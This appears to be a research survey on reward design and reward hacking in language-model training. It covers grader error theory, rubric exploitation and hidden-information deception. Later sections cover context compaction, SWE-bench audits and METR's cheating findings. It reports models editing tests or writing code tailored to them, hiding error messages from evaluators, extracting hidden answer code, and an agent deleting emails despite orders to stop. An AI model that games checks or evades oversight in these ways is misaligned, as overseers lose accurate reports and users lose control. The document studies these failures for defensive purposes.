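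Scoring a solution by its worst step removes the incentive to pad, but it rewards solutions whose worst step looks acceptable to the judge, instead of solutions that reach the right answer. Even with verifiable answers, training collapsed within five updates because of long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct.

Rewarding the form of a response doesn't always lead to obvious padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a model that earned 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the model wrote 6.1 lines on average, and its correct responses had more lines and more arithmetic per line than its incorrect ones. The paper doesn't rule out subtler exploitation. Its test of padding is also weak, because a fourth line earned nothing extra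 and about nine in ten responses already had at least three.

Averaging step scores instead of adding them doesn't prevent padding. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tests a reward in which 40% of the score is the share of steps that a process reward model marks as correct, and 60% is its final verdict. A four-step solution with one mistake has a share of 0.75, but adding 16 trivial correct steps raises this to 0.95. In the paper's experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, models learned to pad their solutions with trivial steps, and also to put everything into one step. One model appended another problem to its response and earned full reward while its test accuracy was close to zero.

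The most successful version used only the judge's final verdict and required a single answer with nothing after it. It averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known correct answers. The gain came from using a different grader, which read the reasoning as well as the answer. Credit assignment was no finer, since every token in a response still received the same advantage.

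## Theorems and experiments on graders that score the wrong thing

When the state is the full history, a reward can express any scoring of finished episodes, but someone still has to build the grader that assigns the scores. A grader can make random mistakes, consistently score something other than what the designer wants, or lack the information it needs. Of these faults, random mistakes usually do the least harm to training.

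### Random errors

Suppose a pass-or-fail grader accepts a wrong response with probability f and rejects a right one with probability g. If the model is right with probability p, its average score is

p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − f − g)

With f = 0.1 and g = 0.2, the average score is 0.1 + 0.7p. A model that is right 40% of the time averages 0.38, and one that is right half the time averages 0.45. As long as f and g are constant and sum to less than 1, a higher success rate gives a higher average score, so the grader ranks policies correctly. If they sum to 1, the score contains no information about success, and if they sum to more than 1, the ranking reverses.

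Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed how such errors affect GRPO. On average, the advantage of a right response exceeds that of a wrong one by (1 − f − g)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. For a model that is right half the time, the difference is 2 with a perfect grader and about 1.4 with the error rates above. Their analysis treats training as a choice among a fixed set of solution types. It predicts that constant error rates slow learning but don't change the result, provided f + g is below 1. They tested this by adding artificial errors while training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python. Accuracy on new problems rose when f + g was below 1 and fell when it was above 1.

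In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) also found that moderate random noise did little harm. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and drew new random errors throughout training. With noise rates of up to 20%, the model finished within 1 percentage point of one trained on clean scores, and at 30% within about 2 points. The confidence intervals allow for larger losses, and the researchers don't claim that the same rates are safe elsewhere.

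A designer who knows the error rates f and g can also correct for them, most obviously by replacing each score with (score − f)/(1 − f − g), which equals the true score on average. But this has no effect if the trainer applies it before GRPO's normalization, which removes any constant shift or rescaling of the scores.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an alternative that needs only g. It skips the normalization and weights an accepted response by g and a rejected one by g − 1. If g is 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8, and a right response is accepted 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If f is 0.1, a wrong response has an average weight of −0.7. Training therefore makes wrong responses less likely and, on average, has no direct effect on right ones. The expected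 update has the same direction as one based on true scores.

### Errors that depend on the response

Real graders' errors often depend on the response, though it is convenient to assume a constant error rate. For example, an answer checker that accepts only decimals may reject a correct fraction every time. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls such errors systematic, because a feature of the response, such as a certain word or its layout, affects whether the grader gets it wrong. A model can learn to produce or avoid that feature, but it can't learn to trigger a random error.

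Cai and colleagues tested errors of this sort on mathematics problems. Their grader accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in a standard format, but 45% in riskier formats, such as decimals or answers without the expected box around them. The two error rates never add up to more than 0.65, but the grader can rank a worse policy above a better one. A policy that is right half the time and always uses the standard format gets an average score of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.575. A policy that is right 90% of the time but always uses a risky format averages 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.515.

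Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved an average of 20.3% of problems on six benchmarks. Training with these errors lowered the average to 17.6%. Two corrections that assumed constant error rates raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%, even though the rates weren't constant. The change in ranking doesn't fully explain the decline, because a right answer in the standard format still had the highest average score.

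A grader's average error rate at the start of training can also be a poor guide to later results. In an arithmetic experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the grader accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the correct number. A stricter version accepted errors on only one side of the correct number, which halved the accepted range. The stricter grader led to worse results, especially for the OLMo model. The likely reason is that one-sided errors push the model steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

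### The theorem on unhackable rewards

The most serious errors are those that training makes more common. Suppose an agent given a coding task either solves the problem, passes the tests with a program that doesn't work, or fails.

| Outcome | Probability before training | Probability after training | Grader's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Test fooled | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
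| Failed | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Training raises the average grade from 0.4 to 0.9 but lowers the true average from 0.4 to 0.3. The share of wrong programs that the grader accepts, f, rises from 0 to 0.6/0.7, or 86%. The grader never rejects a right program, so g is 0 and f + g is below 1 both before and after training. The earlier guarantee fails because f is no longer constant. Someone who measured the grader's error rate on the original model's programs would have found no errors.

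In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when reward hacking is impossible. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. In an unhackable pair, one function may still prefer one of two policies that the other ranks equally.

The main theorem of "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" is that, over all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same result holds when considering only policies that are close to optimal, or only those that are almost deterministic.

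They proved the theorem for finite environments with Markov rewards. A history tree with finite episodes is such an environment, so using the full history as the state offers no escape. The proof is even simpler there. Mixing two policies means choosing one at random before the episode and following it throughout. With ordinary states, this usually requires the agent to remember which one it chose. On a history tree, a single policy can produce the same behaviour by choosing each action as often as the mixture would after that history. The argument then has three steps:

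1. Suppose the grader and the true objective are unhackable and neither is indifferent between all policies. Then some policy is best by both standards, and some policy is worst by both.
2. Mix these two, following the best with probability λ. Expected scores are linear in trajectory probabilities, so both averages rise in a straight line as λ goes from 0 to 1.
3. Take any other policy. Its true average matches that of the mixture at some value of λ, and its average grade matches at some value too. If the two values differed, a mixture halfway between them would be better than the policy by one standard and worse by the other. They must therefore be equal for every policy, so both standards give the same ranking.

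It follows that the average grade must be a positive multiple of the true average, plus a constant. Suppose a pass-or-fail grader scores a model that only writes text. Changing the response to one prompt from wrong to right must then always change the grade by the same multiple of the true improvement. Since the grade and the true score are each either 0 or 1, that multiple must be 1. The grader must therefore be correct about every possible response to any prompt that has both right and wrong ones, and a single consistent mistake among those responses makes it hackable.

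### How strict the definition is

Unhackable graders do exist for smaller sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. If the robot's choices are deterministic, a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen never reverses the true order of two policies. A reward for the attic alone can reverse it, because cleaning the other two rooms is worth more than cleaning the attic but earns nothing.

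They prove that, for any finite set of policies that behave differently, every reward has another reward that is unhackable with respect to it, ranks some of the policies differently, and doesn't value them all equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by adding a condition. If each policy is plotted as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line.

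If policies can be random, even the reward that counts two rooms can rank a worse policy above a better one. Always cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 but gets a reward of 0. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, has a true value of 0.5 and gets an average reward of 0.5. Language models normally sample their responses at random, so random policies are the more relevant case for them.

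A hackable grader doesn't necessarily lead to bad behaviour. Skalse and colleagues say their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, because it counts any pair of policies that the grader and the true reward rank in opposite orders, even pairs that training is very unlikely to reach. Laidlaw and others give a less strict definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). It covers graders whose scores correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and counts such a grader as hackable only if the policy that is best for the grader has a lower true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what a designer needs to know, but whether a grader is hackable in this sense depends on the particular grader and model.

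### Why a weak test suite may do little harm

The outcome depends heavily on what the model does before training. Suppose a reference model solves a problem 40% of the time and passes the tests without solving it 0.1% of the time. Both earn the same score, so the optimal policy with a KL penalty keeps their original ratio of 400 to 1. With β = 0.1, that policy solves the problem 99.7% of the time and passes the tests without solving it about 0.2% of the time.

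On a harder problem, the reference model might find a correct solution 0.1% of the time and pass the tests with a wrong one 1% of the time. The optimal policy then passes with a wrong solution about 90% of the time and solves the problem about 9% of the time. The true success rate still rises, but by many fewer percentage points than the pass rate.

In both cases, the calculation treats each problem separately, but a network might learn to pass the tests on hard problems without solving them and then do the same on problems it could have solved. The true success rate could fall this way, as it does in the table of outcomes.

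In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) measured how a real test suite's mistakes affect training. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and an extended version adds about a hundred more. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 problems, rewarding it for passing the original tests in one set of runs and the extra tests in the other. Each set had five runs of 400 updates, and the two sets differed only in the reward. Zhang registered the main comparison before running it.

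The models trained with the stronger test suite scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new problems graded by the extra tests. The upper confidence limit was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin set in advance. The same comparison in two other model families also stayed within that margin.

The weak tests had nevertheless rewarded many wrong programs. Before training, Zhang had checked a sample of the model's programs against both suites to find problems with unreliable tests. On those problems, 45.9% of the programs that earned a reward failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that 48% were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as extra tests that rejected correct code.

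The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the model had produced the same kinds of wrong output before training. Zhang interprets this to mean that training selected from mistakes the model already made, rather than teaching it to exploit the tests. A right program and a wrong one that both pass the tests earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the wrong one.

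This is good evidence that a flawed grader can be harmless in a short training run, but the test was not demanding. Both sets of runs improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems, which left little improvement for the weak tests to reduce. The models were also small, and Zhang doesn't extend the conclusion to larger models or longer training.

### When only cheating can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version they altered a single expected result, and in the other they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told models to follow the specification and not to modify the tests. Any model that passed had therefore broken the instructions, so the pass rate directly measured cheating.

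GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench that had one altered result and 54% of those that had conflicting tests. These tasks involve fixing bugs in real software. It cheated on only 2.9% of the shorter LiveCodeBench problems with one altered result. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that passed them without meeting the specification.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when told only to implement the specification without changing the tests. When the prompt also told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, the rate fell to 1%. The same change reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 to 33%. On the harder tasks, letting a model hand the problem to a person reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but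 had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores and stopped models from editing the tests, but models could still write code tailored to them.

In these tasks, the agent's history contains the evidence of cheating, including every edit to a test. A reward based on the full history could therefore penalize cheating that a reward based only on whether the tests pass cannot. But the cheating still has to be detected. Language models that Zhong and colleagues used to monitor transcripts caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex ones.

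*ImpossibleBench* measures how finished models behave, so it doesn't show whether training on flawed graders made them cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied that link in November 2025, looking at reward hacking in production training environments. Zhang cites their finding that a model that learns to exploit its reward can become misaligned much more broadly. That result depends on the model's behaviour being a form of cheating, and Zhang notes that an honest but wrong program that happens to pass weak tests is not.

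### Model-based graders and rubrics

Many tasks have no tests to run, so designers use a language model as the grader. Cai and colleagues compared a small model-based grader with a rule-based answer checker on mathematics problems. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Trained with rule-based checker | Trained with model-based grader |
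|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 |

The rule-based checker gave better results than the model-based grader for every model, and training with the model-based grader left Llama worse than before. But Cai and colleagues cite an analysis in which over 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were right. They also cite tests in which model-based graders accepted between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase. Rejecting right answers wastes useful examples, but accepting wrong answers that begin with a stock phrase can teach the model to use the phrase.

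For open-ended tasks, the grader often uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A judge model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. Suppose a medical rubric gives 4 points for telling the user to seek emergency care and 1 point each for six details of presentation. A response with all six details but without that advice scores 0.6, while one with the advice and a single detail scores 0.5.

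A better judge doesn't solve this problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a model trained on medical questions with a strong judge. Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, compared its responses with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

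The same judges made both comparisons, so the reversal suggests that the rubric left out things that matter for quality. It isn't conclusive, because models judging without a rubric may have their own biases. The same caution applies to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which measures hacking by how far the training judge's scores exceed those of a stronger judge from another model family. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge isn't ground truth.

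In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately add known biases to a judge and then train a model against it. Because they know the biases, they can observe when the judge's score starts to diverge from the intended score.

Designers can also try to prevent the problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins, and *Rubric Dropout* randomly omits some criteria at each step so that the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* also mentions an older finding from human-feedback training, that optimizing a learned reward model too far lowers the score given by a more reliable reward model. A grader that is good enough for a short training run may therefore be inadequate for a longer one.

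### Information the grader doesn't have

A grader that correctly judges everything it sees can still give the wrong score if it can't see something important. A grader that sees the agent's full history can assign the expected true score given that history. As explained earlier, this leaves each policy's expected score unchanged. But a human evaluator often sees much less than the agent does, for example only a final report or a log.

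Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, using an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. In a simplified version, the installation works 60% of the time. Success is worth 1 and a visible failure is worth 0. A hidden failure is worth −0.5, because the user doesn't know that anything is wrong. The evaluator sees only the log and scores the episode at what they expect it to be worth.

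| Policy | True average | Average score if the evaluator assumes that errors are always visible | Average score if the evaluator assumes that errors are always hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors visible | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Hides errors | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

A trusting evaluator gives a clean log 1 point, and a suspicious one gives it 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. Each score is correct on average for the policy that evaluator assumes, but both evaluators score hiding errors higher than leaving them visible. Any fixed scores for clean logs and logs with error messages will reward hiding errors unless an error message scores at least as high as a clean log. If it scores higher, the agent has a reason to fail on purpose.

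The expected score no longer works because what the evaluator can infer from a clean log depends on the agent's policy. The agent's history includes the command that hid the error, but the evaluator doesn't see that command. Lang and colleagues show that the evaluator's average would be correct if the evaluator knew the policy and reasoned perfectly, but they call this unrealistic.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" compares two policies when the evaluator's view is a fixed function of what happened. The first is best according to the evaluators' feedback but not truly best, and the second is truly best but not best according to the feedback. The paper proves that the first policy either makes evaluators overestimate it more than the second, which it calls deceptive inflation, or sacrifices true value so that evaluators underestimate it less than the second, which it calls overjustification. A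 student overjustifies, for example, by spending an entire weekly meeting proving that they worked hard, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Training could instead account for what the evaluator can see and is likely to believe. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small settings with simulated evaluators. Ordinary training from feedback produced the wrong policy in all four, while the adjusted method produced the right one in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback didn't contain enough information to determine the true objective.

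More feedback may not supply the missing information. If two objectives differ only in ways that average out given what the evaluator sees and believes, they produce the same feedback. In the software example, an installation that succeeds with error messages suppressed looks the same as one that succeeds with them on, so we can't learn from feedback on the logs how much the evaluator would mind the suppression. Giving the agent a longer memory doesn't help. Lang and colleagues suggest combining quick evaluations of partial records with some more laborious ones of everything that happened, or letting evaluators question the model about what they couldn't see.

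## Audits and incidents in deployed systems

Lang and colleagues studied evaluators that see less than the agent does. In deployed systems, an evaluator can also see more than the agent, because the operator's log may contain every message and tool result while the agent works from a shortened copy.

### What deployed agents keep in their context

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task can produce more than that. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) reports that widely used coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Cursor, mostly handle this by summarizing, a method called context compaction. When the window is nearly full, usually at 90–95%, the software asks the model to summarize its work so far, discards the old context and continues from the summary.

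Anthropic and OpenAI describe the same process in their documentation. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* presents a service that replaces the older turns of a conversation with a summary written by the company's model, Claude. OpenAI's equivalent service shortens the context once it passes a set number of tokens. Its output includes an encrypted item that people aren't meant to interpret, so a developer using the service can't read the item to check what it has kept.

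Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a simpler option that deletes the oldest tool results, such as file contents, and leaves a placeholder. By default, it starts when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. The customer's application still holds the complete history, so two versions of the same episode exist. Anthropic also warns that summaries are less suitable for tasks that require precise recall of early details.

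Evaluations and training can use shortened contexts too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* describes how Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, compacts context, by default once it fills 90% of the window. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes that model as the company's first "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. This implies that the model's context didn't hold the whole history for at least part of its training.

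The context normally holds everything the agent has observed and done in a short conversation, but it often doesn't for tasks that run for hours.

### When the log holds more than the agent can see

Suppose half of an email assistant's users tell it to delete old messages, and the other half tell it to suggest deletions and wait for approval. The inbox is long, so the system compacts the history into a summary that lists the old messages but omits the instruction. A grader then reads the whole log and gives 1 if the assistant followed its instruction and 0 if it didn't.

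Over full histories this reward is Markov, and an agent that could read the whole history could average 1. After compaction, however, both kinds of user lead to the same context. Deleting the messages earns 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so the reward is no longer a function of the agent's context and action. If the agent deletes with probability d, its average score is

½d + ½(1 − d) = ½

whatever d is. The two-state task failed in the same way.

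The agent can score higher by learning to write better summaries. Suppose it records the need for approval 80% of the time, never records permission to delete, and deletes whenever the summary contains no instruction. Its average score rises to 0.9. When a summary contains no instruction, the probability that the user gave permission is now 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83. Deleting after such a summary therefore earns about 0.83 on average, up from 0.5 when the agent never recorded the need for approval.

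When the state is the full history, the designer can replace hidden information with an average that is the same for every policy. Here, however, the average depends on how the agent writes its summaries, so no fixed reward over contexts matches the grader's expected scores for every policy.

*FoldAct* (2025) identifies this shifting relationship as a cause of unstable training in search agents. When poor summaries omit critical information, the reward falls and the next version of the policy gets worse, so it writes even poorer summaries. FoldAct adds a separate reward for summaries that keep the information that led to a success, and a penalty for summaries written when there is no information to summarize.

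Other methods rely on the final score. *ReSum* (2025) scores the final answer 0 or 1 and shares that score among all the segments of an episode between summaries. *CompactionRL* (2026) assigns the final score to the summaries as well. As *RECAP* (2026) points out, this supervises summaries only indirectly, because their effects appear over many later steps. Writing a good summary thus becomes another credit-assignment problem, and RECAP adds a training signal based on how much compaction changes the agent's behaviour.

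### What files preserve and summaries lose

Much of the state of a long task is outside the transcript, in files, databases and servers, and an agent doesn't need to remember what it can look up there again. Anthropic's tools rely on this when they warn Claude to save important information to memory files before old results disappear from its context.

Salle and colleagues tested how much compacting the context affects performance, using the same agent software for every test. The tasks were reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding programs from a working copy and its documentation, and training small language models. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of a million tokens, scores hardly changed when compaction started at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000. At the lower setting, GPT-5.4 compacted its context at least 15 times per run on average.

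GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, did worse with frequent compaction. Its score on reproducing papers was about 0.60 when compaction started at 260,000 tokens or more, but 0.38 at 160,000. Saving the whole old context to a file for the agent to read later lowered the score further, to about 0.24. Making the history available doesn't ensure that the agent will use it well.

These tests could miss small effects because they had only six runs per model and setting, two on each of three papers.

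They attribute the good results to the fixed goal and to the agent's progress being saved on disk. The graders also mostly judged the finished product, so the files contained nearly everything that affected the score. The rules of a task, however, may appear only in the first message. The program-rebuilding task had three: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing from the summary after the first compaction, and about two were missing after the tenth.

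These figures count rules that went missing from the agent's context, not rules the agent broke. But a grader that enforces the missing rules would be scoring the agent on information it no longer has. Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in real coding sessions, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

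A summary can also introduce errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts from widely used systems and found that most call for decisions and next steps. After compaction, the agent can't tell whether such an entry is a fact it observed or a plan the summarizer made up. The paper's method compares each summary with the history and removes entries that the history doesn't support.

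One widely reported incident closely resembles the email example. Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, she said this had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox triggered compaction and the agent lost the instruction.

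*Incident 1542* in the AI Incident Database records that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. The compaction explanation comes from Yue. It could explain why the agent started without approval, but not, by itself, why it continued after being told to stop.

A simple precaution is to keep the user's messages word for word and compress everything else. A forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes OpenAI documentation that describes this approach, though the current service may work differently. Keeping only the most recent turns could drop a rule stated at the start.

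Even an agent with unlimited context would lack some information about its environment. If a second agent edits the same files, or a website changes its prices, the first agent's history won't show the change until that agent looks again.

### Audits of coding tests

Tests that decide whether a coding agent succeeded are a common kind of outcome grader, and OpenAI has audited two well-known sets of them. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from bug reports in open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code, and its changes must pass tests it can't see.

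In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had flaws in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

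The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular implementation. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug, while the tests checked for three.

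An agent may still pass such a test if it saw the original repair during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an unmentioned parameter, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered which software version had introduced that parameter. A trainer who used that test as a grader would reward memory as well as skill at repairing code.

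OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter first selected 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also separately reviewed each one.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, agents and a researcher | SWE-bench Pro, engineers |
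|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| Tasks judged broken | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of those reviewed | 59.4% | 70% | 87% |
| Share of the whole set | 16% | 27.4% | 34.1% |

The shares of reviewed tasks are high partly because OpenAI selected tasks that already looked suspicious. The last row counts all the other tasks as sound, although nobody reviewed them in the same detail, so the true shares may be higher.

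The first audit was also better at finding tests that reject correct work than tests that accept wrong work, because it chose problems that a model kept failing. Tests that accept wrong work tend to produce successes, so this method will usually miss them. The SWE-bench Pro audit did look for tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The agents judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of tasks (about 30), and the engineers in 9.4% (about 69).

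Success rates on SWE-bench Pro also suggest that models can pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the broken tasks they passed must make up at least 10% of the whole set. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, and on others the models may have guessed or remembered a hidden requirement.

For training, a test that accepts incomplete repairs is the greater danger, because it rewards them, whereas an impossible test mainly wastes computation.

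However, benchmarks differ from training graders. A developer can remove unreliable problems from training, add tests or use a different checker. The share of broken tasks also differs from the error rates f and g, which depend on the responses a particular model writes. Still, the audits show that reliable test suites are hard to build. SWE-bench Verified came from an earlier clean-up in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems. After the second audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder reports that the analysis company Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its index of coding agents.

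### One set of runs, three scores

A grader can correctly check a result without determining whether the method was acceptable. In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

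METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
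|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. Other evidence led METR to believe that the model wasn't significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

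The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. A reward based on the full history can express any of the three scoring rules, so the remaining difficulties are choosing a rule and detecting the cheating. The standard method could overestimate the model's ability if some cheating went undetected, or underestimate it if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. These scores come from an evaluation, so they don't show which behaviour OpenAI's training had rewarded.

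An agent may also investigate its grader. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

Neither this incident nor the loss of Yue's instruction shows how often such failures occur. Both became known because something went wrong, and estimating a rate would also require counting comparable episodes in which nothing went wrong.
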